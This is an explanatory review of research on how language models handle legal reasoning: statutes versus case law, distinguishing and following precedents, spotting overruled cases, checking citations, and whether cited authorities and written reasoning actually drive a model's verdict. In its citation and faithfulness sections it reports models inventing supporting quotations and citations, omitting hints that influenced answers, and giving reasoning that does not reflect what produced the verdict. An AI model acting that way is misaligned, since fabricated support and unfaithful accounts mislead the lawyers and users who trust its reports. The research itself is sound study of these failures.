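Models may lean toward statutes even without retrieval. *Place Matters* tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, on 100 everyday problems from a Reddit legal advice forum. The problems concerned housing, employment, family, crime and traffic, and each model was given every problem for each of three cities. Of the laws the models cited, 88.5% were codified and only 1.4% were case law.

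The design favored statutes because the prompt asked for an answer and a supporting law with a pinpoint reference, a format that suits section numbers better than judgments. Many of the problems can also be answered from a code. When a tenant in Los Angeles asked how long a landlord could keep a deposit, the model correctly answered 21 days and cited the California Civil Code, though it got the subsection wrong. A lawyer might well have cited the same statute and no cases.

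A model might also state a statute as courts have interpreted it but cite only the statute, so the percentages don't measure how often the models ignored a relevant precedent. They suggest that a user who asks for "the law" on a problem will mostly get a statutory provision, and should ask separately how courts have read it.

### Supplying the cases as well

Lawyers can already find the cases that interpret a statute through annotated codes, which print summaries of court decisions under each section, and citators, which list the later decisions that cite a source. Murugapandian proposes building the same connections into retrieval with a graph, a database that stores links between documents. When the software finds a statute, it follows the links and adds the decisions that interpret or override it. A search for the statute at issue in *Yates* would then also return the opinion, even if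 the opinion barely resembled the user's question.

Molfetta and colleagues' results with true text suggest that this can work. Each question concerned two linked acts, and including both in the prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 70.5% to 97.5%. In some questions, one act implicitly repealed another, a little like a decision that narrows a statute without changing its words. Gemini answered 98.8% of those correctly, but Llama-3.1 8B answered only 62.1% correctly.

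*NyayaRAG* gives a model the facts of an actual Indian case along with relevant statutes and similar earlier decisions. This added material significantly improved the model's outcome predictions and explanations. But predicting what a court did is a different task from applying the law correctly, and a gain from statutes and earlier decisions combined doesn't show how much the decisions contributed.

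A system that links statutes to cases still has to choose which cases to include. Thousands of decisions may cite a single rule of evidence, and most of them will be irrelevant to the user's facts or come from courts that don't bind the one hearing the case. Including them all could make the controlling decision harder to find.

A practice guide, which is a manual for handling a type of case in a particular jurisdiction, avoids some of this because an expert selects the material. A good one combines the statute and the leading cases into instructions, so the model doesn't have to work out how they fit together. Zubaer and colleagues cite an earlier German study in which condensed examination guidelines helped models more than full-text legal sources did.

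In *If You Give an LLM a Legal Practice Guide*, Doyle and Tucker (2024) added excerpts from legal practice guides to models' prompts. The excerpts tended to help, but models often failed straightforward questions even when the guide gave clear instructions. Doyle and Tucker would expect any lawyer with the same information to answer those questions correctly. Results varied unpredictably between models and areas of law. Splitting a question into smaller ones sometimes improved the answers and sometimes made them much worse.

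In the same experiments, o1 and o3-mini, which were then new reasoning models, did not do consistently better. Both are now well behind the leading models, so the failure rate has probably changed. In those tests, at least, the models already had the relevant guidance, so better retrieval would not have fixed their mistakes.

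## Can models compare, distinguish and follow precedents?

Courts rarely spell out which facts of a case mattered. A lawyer who wants to rely on a precedent has to identify the facts that led to the result, compare them with those of the new case, and decide whether any difference justifies a different outcome. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats this process as central to legal reasoning and notes that the two sides in a lawsuit often use the facts of an earlier case to argue for different versions of its holding. Shared vocabulary is not a reliable sign that a precedent applies, as the gun trades in *Smith* and *Watson* showed.

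### Factors and distinctions

Researchers who study this kind of comparison often describe a case as a set of factors, which are recurring fact patterns that each favor one side. A classic list, from a system called CATO, has 26 factors for disputes over trade secrets, the valuable business information that a company keeps confidential. For example, security measures favor the plaintiff who owns the secret, while disclosing the information to outsiders favors the defendant.

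The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) represents a real precedent, the *Yokana* case, by three factors and its result, a loss for the plaintiff. The table compares *Yokana* with an invented case in which Hale, a valve maker, sues a competitor.

| Factor | Favors | *Yokana* | Hale's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee brought development information to the defendant | Plaintiff | Yes | Yes |
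| The plaintiff disclosed the information to outsiders | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| Competitors could learn it by taking the product apart | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| The outsiders had to keep the information confidential | Plaintiff | No | Yes |
| The employee had developed the product alone | Defendant | No | Yes |

A model that matched phrases would predict that Hale loses too, because both companies disclosed their secrets to outsiders. Hale's lawyer would reply that the outsiders Hale told had promised confidentiality.

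That reply relies on a distinction. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) counts a factor as a distinction if it helped the winner of the precedent and is missing from the new case, or if it favors the side that lost the precedent and appears only in the new case. The confidentiality promises are a distinction because they favor the plaintiff, who lost *Yokana*. The employee's solo work is also a difference, but it favors the defendant, who won *Yokana* without it, so it gives a court no reason to depart from the precedent.

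To downplay the distinction, the competitor would need to find something equivalent in *Yokana*. If the *Yokana* plaintiff had kept its drawings in a safe, the competitor could argue that this plaintiff also tried to protect its secret and still lost. But the only factor in that plaintiff's favor concerns how the defendant got the information. Hale's distinction is therefore significant, meaning that Hale can emphasize it and the competitor can't explain it away. Hale might still lose, because anyone who buys the valve can take it apart.

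### Three tasks of rising difficulty

Zhang and colleagues tested models on this analysis in three tasks:

1. List all the distinctions between a new case and a precedent.
2. Decide whether a lawyer could emphasize a given distinction and whether the opponent could downplay it.
3. Find all the significant distinctions.

Each task had 253 computer-generated problems, with four factors in each case. For the second and third tasks, the prompt included a diagram linking factors to broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep its information secret. Some links were weak, and a strong factor on the other side could cancel them. A program applied the formal rules to find the correct answers.

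| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3-235B, non-thinking version | 100% | 30.04% | 0% |

All of these models date from 2025 and are well behind the best of late 2026.

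The perfect scores on the first task are weak evidence of legal reasoning. The prompt stated which side each factor favored, so a model only had to compare two labeled lists, which a short program could do.

On the third task, an answer was wrong if it missed or added even one distinction. One published problem had four distinctions. A model that judged each one correctly 79% of the time, as the thinking version of Qwen3 did on the second task, would get all four right about 38% of the time, close to Qwen3's actual score of 34% on the third task. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 72%, far above its actual 23%, so accumulated errors alone don't explain its score. The third task's problems may have been harder, since the researchers generated them separately, or GPT-5 may have read one of the rules differently from the program.

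The middle column is also hard to interpret. The paper describes the second task as requiring two yes-or-no answers, but the published prompt contains only one question, whether the distinction is significant. If the models answered only that question, guessing would be right about half the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did only moderately better.

On one problem, GPT-OSS-120B correctly listed all four distinctions, including the fact that the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. It then wrongly labeled this distinction significant because it found nothing in the precedent that supported the same broader issue. But the defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported that issue by another route through the diagram.

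Zhang and colleagues also report that models consistently use more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 reasoning tokens (word fragments) when it was wrong and 3,081 when it was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers in both of the harder tasks. Hard problems probably take longer and produce more errors, so the pattern doesn't show that long reasoning causes mistakes. The thinking version of Qwen3 did far better than the non-thinking one, so extra reasoning seems to have helped.

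The formal setting leaves out much of a lawyer's work. The models received factors instead of opinions, so they never had to read an account of the facts and decide which factors were present, a question the parties often dispute. The problems also covered only trade secrets, and the rules for weighing factors were fixed in advance. A low score on the third task therefore shows difficulty applying several linked rules, but not that a model would rely on shared wording when it reads two real opinions.

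### Following the outcome or the facts

Decision-support software often shows a model similar past cases alongside a written rule. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to the facts of those cases or to their recorded outcomes. The study used 65 borderline consumer requests, rather than lawsuits, under nine public policies on matters such as refunds and warranties.

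In one request, a guest wants a refund from Airbnb because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that don't work but excludes minor inconveniences. The researchers showed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash this request with three weaker claims, such as one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. When the record showed that Airbnb had denied those claims, the model approved the refund in none of six runs. When the record showed that Airbnb had approved them, the model approved the refund every time.

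The table shows, in percentage points, how two changes affect the approval rate. The first switches the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve". The second replaces weak past claims with strong ones when the record shows no outcomes.

| Model | Outcomes changed to "approve" | Strong past claims instead of weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
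| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded outcomes. For the other three, including the largest Claude and GPT models in the test, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Telling DeepSeek not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect only from 39 points to 29.

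The recorded outcome is a surface cue here because the prompt told the models to decide by the written criteria. In court, however, the outcome of a binding precedent carries authority. A model that follows outcomes might therefore do well in a test of precedent, but this approach would fail if the facts differed from those of the precedent.

The second column shows that all seven models responded to the facts. They became less willing to approve the refund, because ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a rental with no running water at all. Yao and colleagues could not tell whether this was a reasonable way of distinguishing the cases or a bias caused by the contrast. It sometimes reduced accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with human annotators 94.9% of the time without past cases, and less often with every set of past cases that had no recorded outcomes.

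*Silicon Formalism* describes more favorable evidence from an earlier experiment, in which GPT consistently followed the relevant precedent whether or not the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically.

### Recognizing an overruled precedent

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can recognize an overruling in 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. In every pair, a majority of the Court had explicitly overruled the earlier decision. The prompt contained the full text of the later case, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and one of three questions:

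- Which case or cases did this decision overrule?
- Did this decision overrule the earlier case, which the question names? The answer is always yes.
- Did the earlier case overrule this decision? The answer is always no.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm it | Reject the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
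| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

Some mistakes on the first question were omissions. For example, one answer named only one of the two decisions that *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled. Other mistakes look more like surface matching. When asked what *Garland v. Washington* overruled, a model answered *Rogers v. Peck*, which the opinion mentions but does not overrule. Another answer gave a decision from 1925, although *Garland* was decided in 1914.

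A model can answer the third question without reading the opinion, because the prompt gave the years and a court can't overrule a later decision. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow logic like this rather than legal understanding. The perfect scores are consistent with that, but a model that had understood the opinion would also answer no. None of the three questions asks whether a decision overruled an earlier case that it merely cites. That would be a better test, because the dates wouldn't reveal the answer.

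Some other results are puzzling. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled case 73% of the time, yet when the question supplied the name, it answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 pairs. Qwen3 scored 2% on a question whose answer is in the text, which is low enough to warrant checking for a technical fault.

GPT-5 did much worse on older cases. It named the overruled decisions in 127 of 154 pairs since 1954 (82%), 35 of 65 from 1882 to 1953 (54%), and 6 of 17 before that (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75%, 72% and 65% for the same periods, and its drop in the earliest period amounts to about two of the 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to archaic language and training data weighted toward modern law. GPT-5 may also have remembered well-known modern overrulings without finding them in the opinion. Asking the same questions without the opinion would help separate these explanations.

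Courts can weaken a precedent without overruling it, for example by criticizing it or limiting it to its facts. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models passages from 239 later cases and asked how each court had treated the precedent. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with five broad categories (79.1%), and GPT-5-mini scored highest with more detailed labels (67.7%). A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would score 65% on the broad categories, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the 239 cases. Gemini also missed 9 of the 30 citations in which the precedent was no longer good law.

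One of Gemini's errors looks like phrase matching. Gemini reported that a court had limited *Kail v. Heckler*, but the court had only rejected a claimant's overbroad reading of that case. The passage did contain narrowing language, which applied to the claimant's argument.

The risk of relying on outdated decisions already affects how people build legal tools. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool that covers past briefs and internal guidance instead of all case law, partly because software still cannot reliably detect overturned decisions.

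### Identifying holdings

*Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* tested eight models on CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 multiple-choice questions from US court opinions. Each question quotes a passage that cites a case but removes the description of that case's holding, which the model must pick from five options. The wrong options are real holdings with similar wording. GPT-4o did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.744 on a scale from 0 to 1.

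To check for contamination, the study had a language model replace the case names and citations in each passage with invented ones. GPT-4o's score fell only to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

This is good evidence against simple recall of case names, but weaker evidence against surface matching, because the rest of the passage stayed the same. In one question, the passage concerns the Coast Guard searching a vessel, and only the correct option mentions searches on the high seas. All eight models answered correctly, but a reader who knew no law could have done the same. The models also never saw the cited opinion, so the test measures how well they match a holding to its context, not whether they can extract one from a judgment.

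Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, repeated the test on newer models with similar results. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74% of the time from the citation alone, compared with 20% for guessing, so it had prior knowledge of many of the cases. But it scored 84% on the passage with the citation removed, so most questions could be answered without that knowledge.

Demir then replaced the correct holding in 1,670 questions with a similarly worded one from another case, and added the option "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash chose one of the wrong holdings 38% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67%, Claude Haiku 5.5 81% and GPT-4o-mini 86%. Matching topics would produce these errors, but so would a bias against answering "none of these". These are mostly small, inexpensive models that ran with little or no reasoning, and larger ones may choose wrong holdings less often.

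Models sometimes fail to recognize that a citation doesn't support a claim, even when they are given the cited text. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with legal claims on 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the text came from an unrelated case, the models detected the mismatch at least 93% of the time. When it came from the wrong page of the right case, they detected it only 37–61% of the time for citations from court opinions and 52–83% for those from lawyers' briefs.

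One claim quoted a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". The page that GPT-5 received was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City and didn't contain the quotation. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway and invented a supporting sentence. Verma found such invented support in about two thirds of the GPT-5 errors he examined. Some of the wrong pages may have supported the claim by chance, but that can't explain the cases where the quotation was missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to check the page itself, its detection rate on court opinions rose from 37% to 52%, and its false alarm rate rose by only one percentage point. Most other models also detected more errors, but they rejected more valid citations too.

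### Looking for factors inside a model

The three-task experiment gave models the factors as labels, but a model that reads an ordinary description of a dispute has to recognize them itself. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for signs of this recognition inside three small open models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B.

As a model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Zhang and Ashley trained simple classifiers to predict from these numbers whether a short passage contained a given CATO factor. They used about 7,900 passages written by a language model, training the classifiers on half and testing them on the other half. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random passage with the factor above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For all 26 factors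 in all three models, the best score was at least 0.998.

The activations therefore contain the information, but it may only be information about wording, because a classifier that used just the words and word pairs in the passages was also nearly perfect. In Qwen3-1.7B, the best single internal signal was the same for two different factors: that the defendant could have learned the secret by reverse engineering, and that it actually did. This suggests sensitivity to the topic more than to the legal difference, although the classifiers that used all the activations did almost perfectly on each factor.

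Zhang and Ashley propose harder passages that keep the wording but change the legal facts, such as one where someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. These would work like conflict cases, because a word counter would report the factor and a lawyer would not. The study also didn't test whether the models use these signals when they answer a question. Researchers could test this by suppressing a signal and checking whether the answer changes.

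## Does the authority a model cites decide its answer?

When a model cites Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and finds a violation, it may have reached that verdict from the facts alone and added the article because legal answers normally cite one. Lawyers read a citation as a reason, so they will assume that the model applied Article 8 and might have answered differently under another article. The answer could be worded identically whether or not the model applied the article.

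*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of using language models to interpret legal texts, explains that people mostly accept judges' opinions as legitimate because the opinions work forward from source materials to a conclusion. A citation that a model adds after reaching its verdict doesn't give the verdict that legitimacy, even if the citation is accurate.

Models still invent citations, which is a separate problem. *Legal Hallucination* tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that GPT-5.1 invented citations significantly more often than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

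*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes two errors a model can make when it reports its sources. In an omission, a source influenced the answer and the model doesn't mention it. In a false attribution, the model names a source that had no influence. The paper combines the two error rates into one score:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that names the governing article in every answer never omits an article that mattered, so its omission rate is 0%. But it also names the article in every case where the article didn't matter, so its false-attribution rate is 100%. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as tossing a coin to decide whether to name the article. Readers can't use a citation that appears in every answer to tell which verdicts depended on the article.

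### Swapping the authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this dependence directly. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. All seven are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model receives the facts of a case and a question about one authority, the target. The prompt tells it to reason step by step, name the authority it relies on, and finish with a verdict in a fixed format.
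2. The model receives the same facts with a different authority, the control.
3. The researchers compare the two verdicts and count how often they differ.
4. They also read the model's internal states at the end of each sentence, to see when the verdict forms.

Sadhu and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case in which prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without his consent. The target is Article 8, which protects private and family life, and the control is Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that takes the articles into account would probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. A model that finds both violated might just be reacting to the prison's bad behavior.

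A change of verdict can show that the verdict depends on the authority in the question, but not that the model interpreted either article correctly. Article 8 and the facts both mention private life and correspondence, so a model that only matched phrases would also get both answers right.

Sadhu and colleagues used four datasets, and "authority" means something different in each. In human rights cases it is an article of the Convention. In US Supreme Court opinions it is a subject area, such as criminal procedure, and the task is to classify whether the opinion belongs to it. They acknowledge that this is the loosest use of the word. In confidentiality agreements it is an obligation that the contract may or may not contain. In CaseHOLD, the multiple-choice test on court holdings, it is the cited case, whose name they replaced with "Doe v. Roe".

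The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. The table shows how often their verdicts changed with the first pair of authorities in each dataset.

| Model | Human rights | Supreme Court | Contracts | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% | 30.0% | 48.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 16.7% |
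| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 60.0% | 43.3% | 8.3% |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 33.3% | 70.0% | 43.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.0% | 76.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

Legal-Δ-14B had extra training in legal reasoning, though the researchers had to reconstruct it from published parts. It changed 33.3% of its verdicts on the human rights cases, and the 70-billion-parameter model changed 40.0%. Both rates are within the range of the other five models. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Legal-Δ-14B was built from, changed 26.7% on the same cases. The legal training may have raised the rate a little, but the difference is only about two cases in 30.

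Each figure is based on about 30 cases, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3-14B's 31.0% runs from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. When the researchers instead compared Article 6 (fair trial) with Article 14 (discrimination), all five models they tested changed their verdicts more often than with the first pair, in 46.4% to 65.5% of cases.

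Some verdicts change whenever a prompt changes at all. To estimate how many, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8 without changing the article or the facts. This changed 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts of the same five models. Swapping Article 8 for Article 3 changed at least twice as many verdicts for each model, so the article in the question had some influence.

### How many verdicts should change?

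Sadhu and colleagues conclude from the gap between the naming rates and the verdict changes that a model's naming an authority is weak evidence that its verdict depends on it. The naming rates are partly a product of the design, because the prompt required the models to name an authority. The verdict changes need a benchmark, because even a perfect model would not change every verdict. If guards beat a detainee and also read his letters, they may have violated both articles, and if they did neither, they may have violated neither article.

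In the contracts, the correct answers for the two obligations differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a model that answered every question correctly would change its verdict 40% of the time. The six models changed theirs 43.3% to 50.0% of the time, which is slightly more often than they should have, though far below the naming rate of nearly 100%.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore also report results for the cases where the correct answers differ. Subtracting these from the contract totals gives the number of changes in the remaining cases, where the verdict should have stayed the same.

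| Model | Changed when it should | Changed when it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8 of 12 | 6 of 17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 10 | 7 of 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 8 of 12 | 5 of 18 |

Overall, the models changed their verdicts in 64% of the cases where they should have and 34% of the cases where they should not have. Despite many mistakes, most of the models were responding to the obligation in the question. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which changed its verdicts about equally often in both groups.

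For the human rights and Supreme Court data, the researchers drew new samples in which exactly one of the two authorities gave a positive answer, so a perfect model would change every verdict.

| Model | Human rights, answers differ | Supreme Court, answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% |
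| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% |

These are the most convincing results in the paper, because every unchanged verdict means that the model got one of its two answers wrong. They still don't show why. A model that considered each article carefully but often misjudged it would also leave many verdicts unchanged. If it is right about the target with probability *a* and about the control with probability *b*, and its mistakes are independent, then it gives different verdicts when both are right or both are wrong:

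share of verdicts changed = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

A model with 80% accuracy on both questions would change 68% of its verdicts, one that guessed at random would change half, and one that ignored the authority would change none. Most figures in the table are close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

Qwen3-8B got 88.9% of its answers right in the main sample, so it was not guessing about Article 8. If it had been equally accurate on Article 3 and its mistakes were independent, it should have changed about 80% of its verdicts, but it changed only 48.1%. Either it was much worse at judging Article 3 or it tended to give the same verdict for both articles. Reporting accuracy separately for each article would help to tell these apart. Llama-3-8B changed only 21.4% of its verdicts, which is too low for guessing, so it probably did tend to repeat a verdict. But it was right only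 48.1% of the time in the main human rights sample, where half the correct answers were "violation", so it had little ability to judge these cases.

The researchers did not run this check on Llama-3.3-70B. Its rate of 76.7% on the Supreme Court data may be close to correct, because each opinion has only one main subject. When the question switches to economic activity, the answer should change for all 15 opinions about criminal procedure and for any of the other 15 that concern economic activity. The model also classified 96.7% of the opinions correctly, so the largest model in the study may have been relying on the question about as much as it should, at least on this task.

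Another control has a similar problem. To measure the general instability of the verdicts, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the second authority with a placeholder that has no legal standing. This changed 10.0% to 51.7% of the verdicts on the human rights cases. But nobody can violate an authority that doesn't exist, so a careful model should switch to "no violation" in each of the 15 cases where there was a real violation of Article 8. A rate of about 50% would then be correct, so Qwen3-14B's 51.7% doesn't necessarily indicate instability.

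### When the case name is redundant

CaseHOLD produced the lowest rates, from 0.0% to 21.7%. These are the easiest to misread because the swap removed only a name and left the passage around the citation, the five possible holdings and the correct answer unchanged.

A reader can often choose the right holding without knowing the case's name, as the Coast Guard question and Demir's test without citations showed. When that is so, changing the name to "Doe v. Roe" removes nothing the reader needs, so the choice should not change.

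Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the case name may be redundant, and they base their main argument on the other three datasets. Qwen3-8B's 0.0% also comes from only 18 of the 30 passages, because their software found a case name in 24 and the model gave usable answers for 18 of those. To test whether a precedent decides the answer, a researcher would have to change what the precedent held and check whether the model's conclusion changed too.

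### Reading the verdict as it forms

The fourth step looks for the moment when the model settles on an answer. At the end of each sentence, the researchers take the model's hidden state *h*, the list of numbers it has computed at that point, and convert it into a probability for every word the model could write next:

*P* = softmax(*W* × LN(*h*))

LN rescales the numbers. *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final hidden state into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers call this method the logit lens. For the Supreme Court and contract questions, Sadhu and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For the human rights cases, they counted how many of the 200 most likely words pointed toward or away from a violation, correcting for words that were common throughout.

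A reading counts as clear if the top answer scores at least 1.5 times as high as the second. The model commits to an answer at the earliest sentence from which every reading is clear and gives the same answer as the last one. For example, if the readings after each of six sentences are "unclear, no violation, violation, unclear, violation, violation", the model committed at the fifth sentence.

If a model committed to an answer before it named the article, the article could hardly have been its reason. The human rights tests found no case of this, but Sadhu and colleagues note that the test may have been unable to detect one. The models usually restated the question, including the article, in their opening sentence, and the first reading came at the end of that sentence.

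They also checked whether the model named the authority again once it had committed. With Articles 8 and 3, it did so in 20.0% to 70.0% of cases, depending on the model. A repeated mention did not show whether the verdict depended on the authority. On the Supreme Court data, Qwen3-14B named the subject area again every time and changed the fewest verdicts (30.0%), while Legal-Δ-14B never named it again and changed 70.0%.

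Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the models first name the authority as a formality and then decide mostly from the facts. Their data are consistent with this but don't test it, since a model can use an authority without naming it again. A more direct test would be to alter the model's internal representation of the authority partway through its reasoning and see whether the verdict changes.

*Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, a small student project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, provides some evidence that verdicts form during the reasoning. They wrote 92 criminal cases with the help of a language model and gave them to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. After each sentence of its reasoning, they inserted the word "VERDICT:" and measured whether the model leaned toward guilt or innocence.

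In one case, police found 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's apartment. Above 28 grams, the law presumed that he meant to sell it, unless he could show otherwise. The model leaned sharply toward guilt after a sentence about the quantity and the drug paraphernalia. It moved back toward neutral after the next sentence, which gave Brooks's explanation that he used the scale for his diet and the bags for food. In some cases the leaning reversed late in the reasoning. If the model had fixed its verdict at the start and the rest of its reasoning had no effect, its leaning should not have changed.

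JeaniceK and colleagues also replaced individual sentences in the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that the sentences that most affected the verdict usually recalled facts. This fits the idea that facts drive the decision. However, the evidence in these cases was deliberately ambiguous, so a careful human judge would also have spent most of the time on the facts.

### Does the answer follow from the reasoning?

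Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The swap experiment tests one part of it, the link between the authority and the verdict. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests another part, the link between the reasoning and the verdict. Its 7,186 questions include 1,082 multiple-choice legal questions.

Each model first answers a question normally. The researchers then ask it again, but begin its reasoning for it with a plausible argument that contains a mistake and leads to a wrong answer. The model continues from there. They count the model as faithful on that question if it meets three conditions:

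- Its original reasoning and answer take the same position, or it explains why they differ.
- Its output after the planted argument is consistent in the same way.
- The position of its reasoning or its answer changes from the first time.

The test includes a question only if the planted argument contradicts the model's original position. Across 12 open-weight reasoning models, the average score was 70.17% in law, the highest of the seven subjects, compared with 28.06% in mathematics and 24.18% in writing code. Scores in law ranged from 39.58% for gpt-oss-120b to 91.04% for DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-32B.

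A lawyer may not want a model that scores high here, because a model counts as faithful if it accepts the planted argument and follows it to the wrong answer. A model that identifies the mistake, explains it and returns to its original answer fails the third condition. Han and colleagues suggest that models score better in law because legal questions allow several defensible lines of argument, so a model can continue from a bad start without contradicting itself. In mathematics, it more often has to correct the error, and it may do so without stating the correction.

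Accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness after accounting for differences between models and subjects. A model can also do well on this measure of faithfulness but badly on the measure used by Sadhu and colleagues. For example, if a model decides a human rights case entirely from the sympathetic facts and says so in its reasoning, its verdict could follow from that reasoning without depending on the article.

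*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of general-knowledge questions whose correct answers must differ, as in the best part of the swap experiment. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, on the grounds that they are in different hemispheres. When the researchers reversed the question, it usually answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" supposedly means little for places on different continents. Each explanation sounds reasonable to a reader who hasn't seen the other.

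Across 4,834 such pairs, the share with systematic contradictions was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These rates are far lower than the share of unchanged verdicts in the legal test, partly because Arcuschin and colleagues asked every question ten times and counted only large, consistent differences, while Sadhu and colleagues compared single answers. Comparing rivers is also easier than applying the Convention. The results suggest that stronger models might do much better on the legal swap, but geography questions alone are not enough to establish that.

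Other studies plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 general exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hint most often, 89.9% of the time, and Seed-1.6-Flash least often, 39.7% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Many legal products show only the final answer, so a lawyer who relies on it could miss an influence that was acknowledged in the reasoning.

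These failures are omissions, which are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they may seem. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that the hint test had flagged counted as faithful on other measures. For a legal citation, the more serious risk is false attribution, which hint tests like Young's don't measure.

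### Changing the facts, and filling gaps in a contract

A researcher can also keep the law fixed and change the facts. Sadhu and colleagues describe one such experiment, FACET (Jambula, 2026), which used US tort cases, where one person sues another for a wrong such as negligence. FACET tested whether models changed their account of which factors mattered when the facts changed. They did so for moderately well-known factors but not for the most standard ones.

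Suppose a shopper slips on a wet floor, and the model's explanation treats the lack of a warning sign as decisive. If a researcher adds a sign to the facts and the explanation still lists the missing warning, the model is repeating a factor that usually appears in such cases, which would be a surface cue in the explanation. But an unchanged explanation is not always wrong, because a standard factor can remain relevant after the facts change, for instance if the sign was too small to read.

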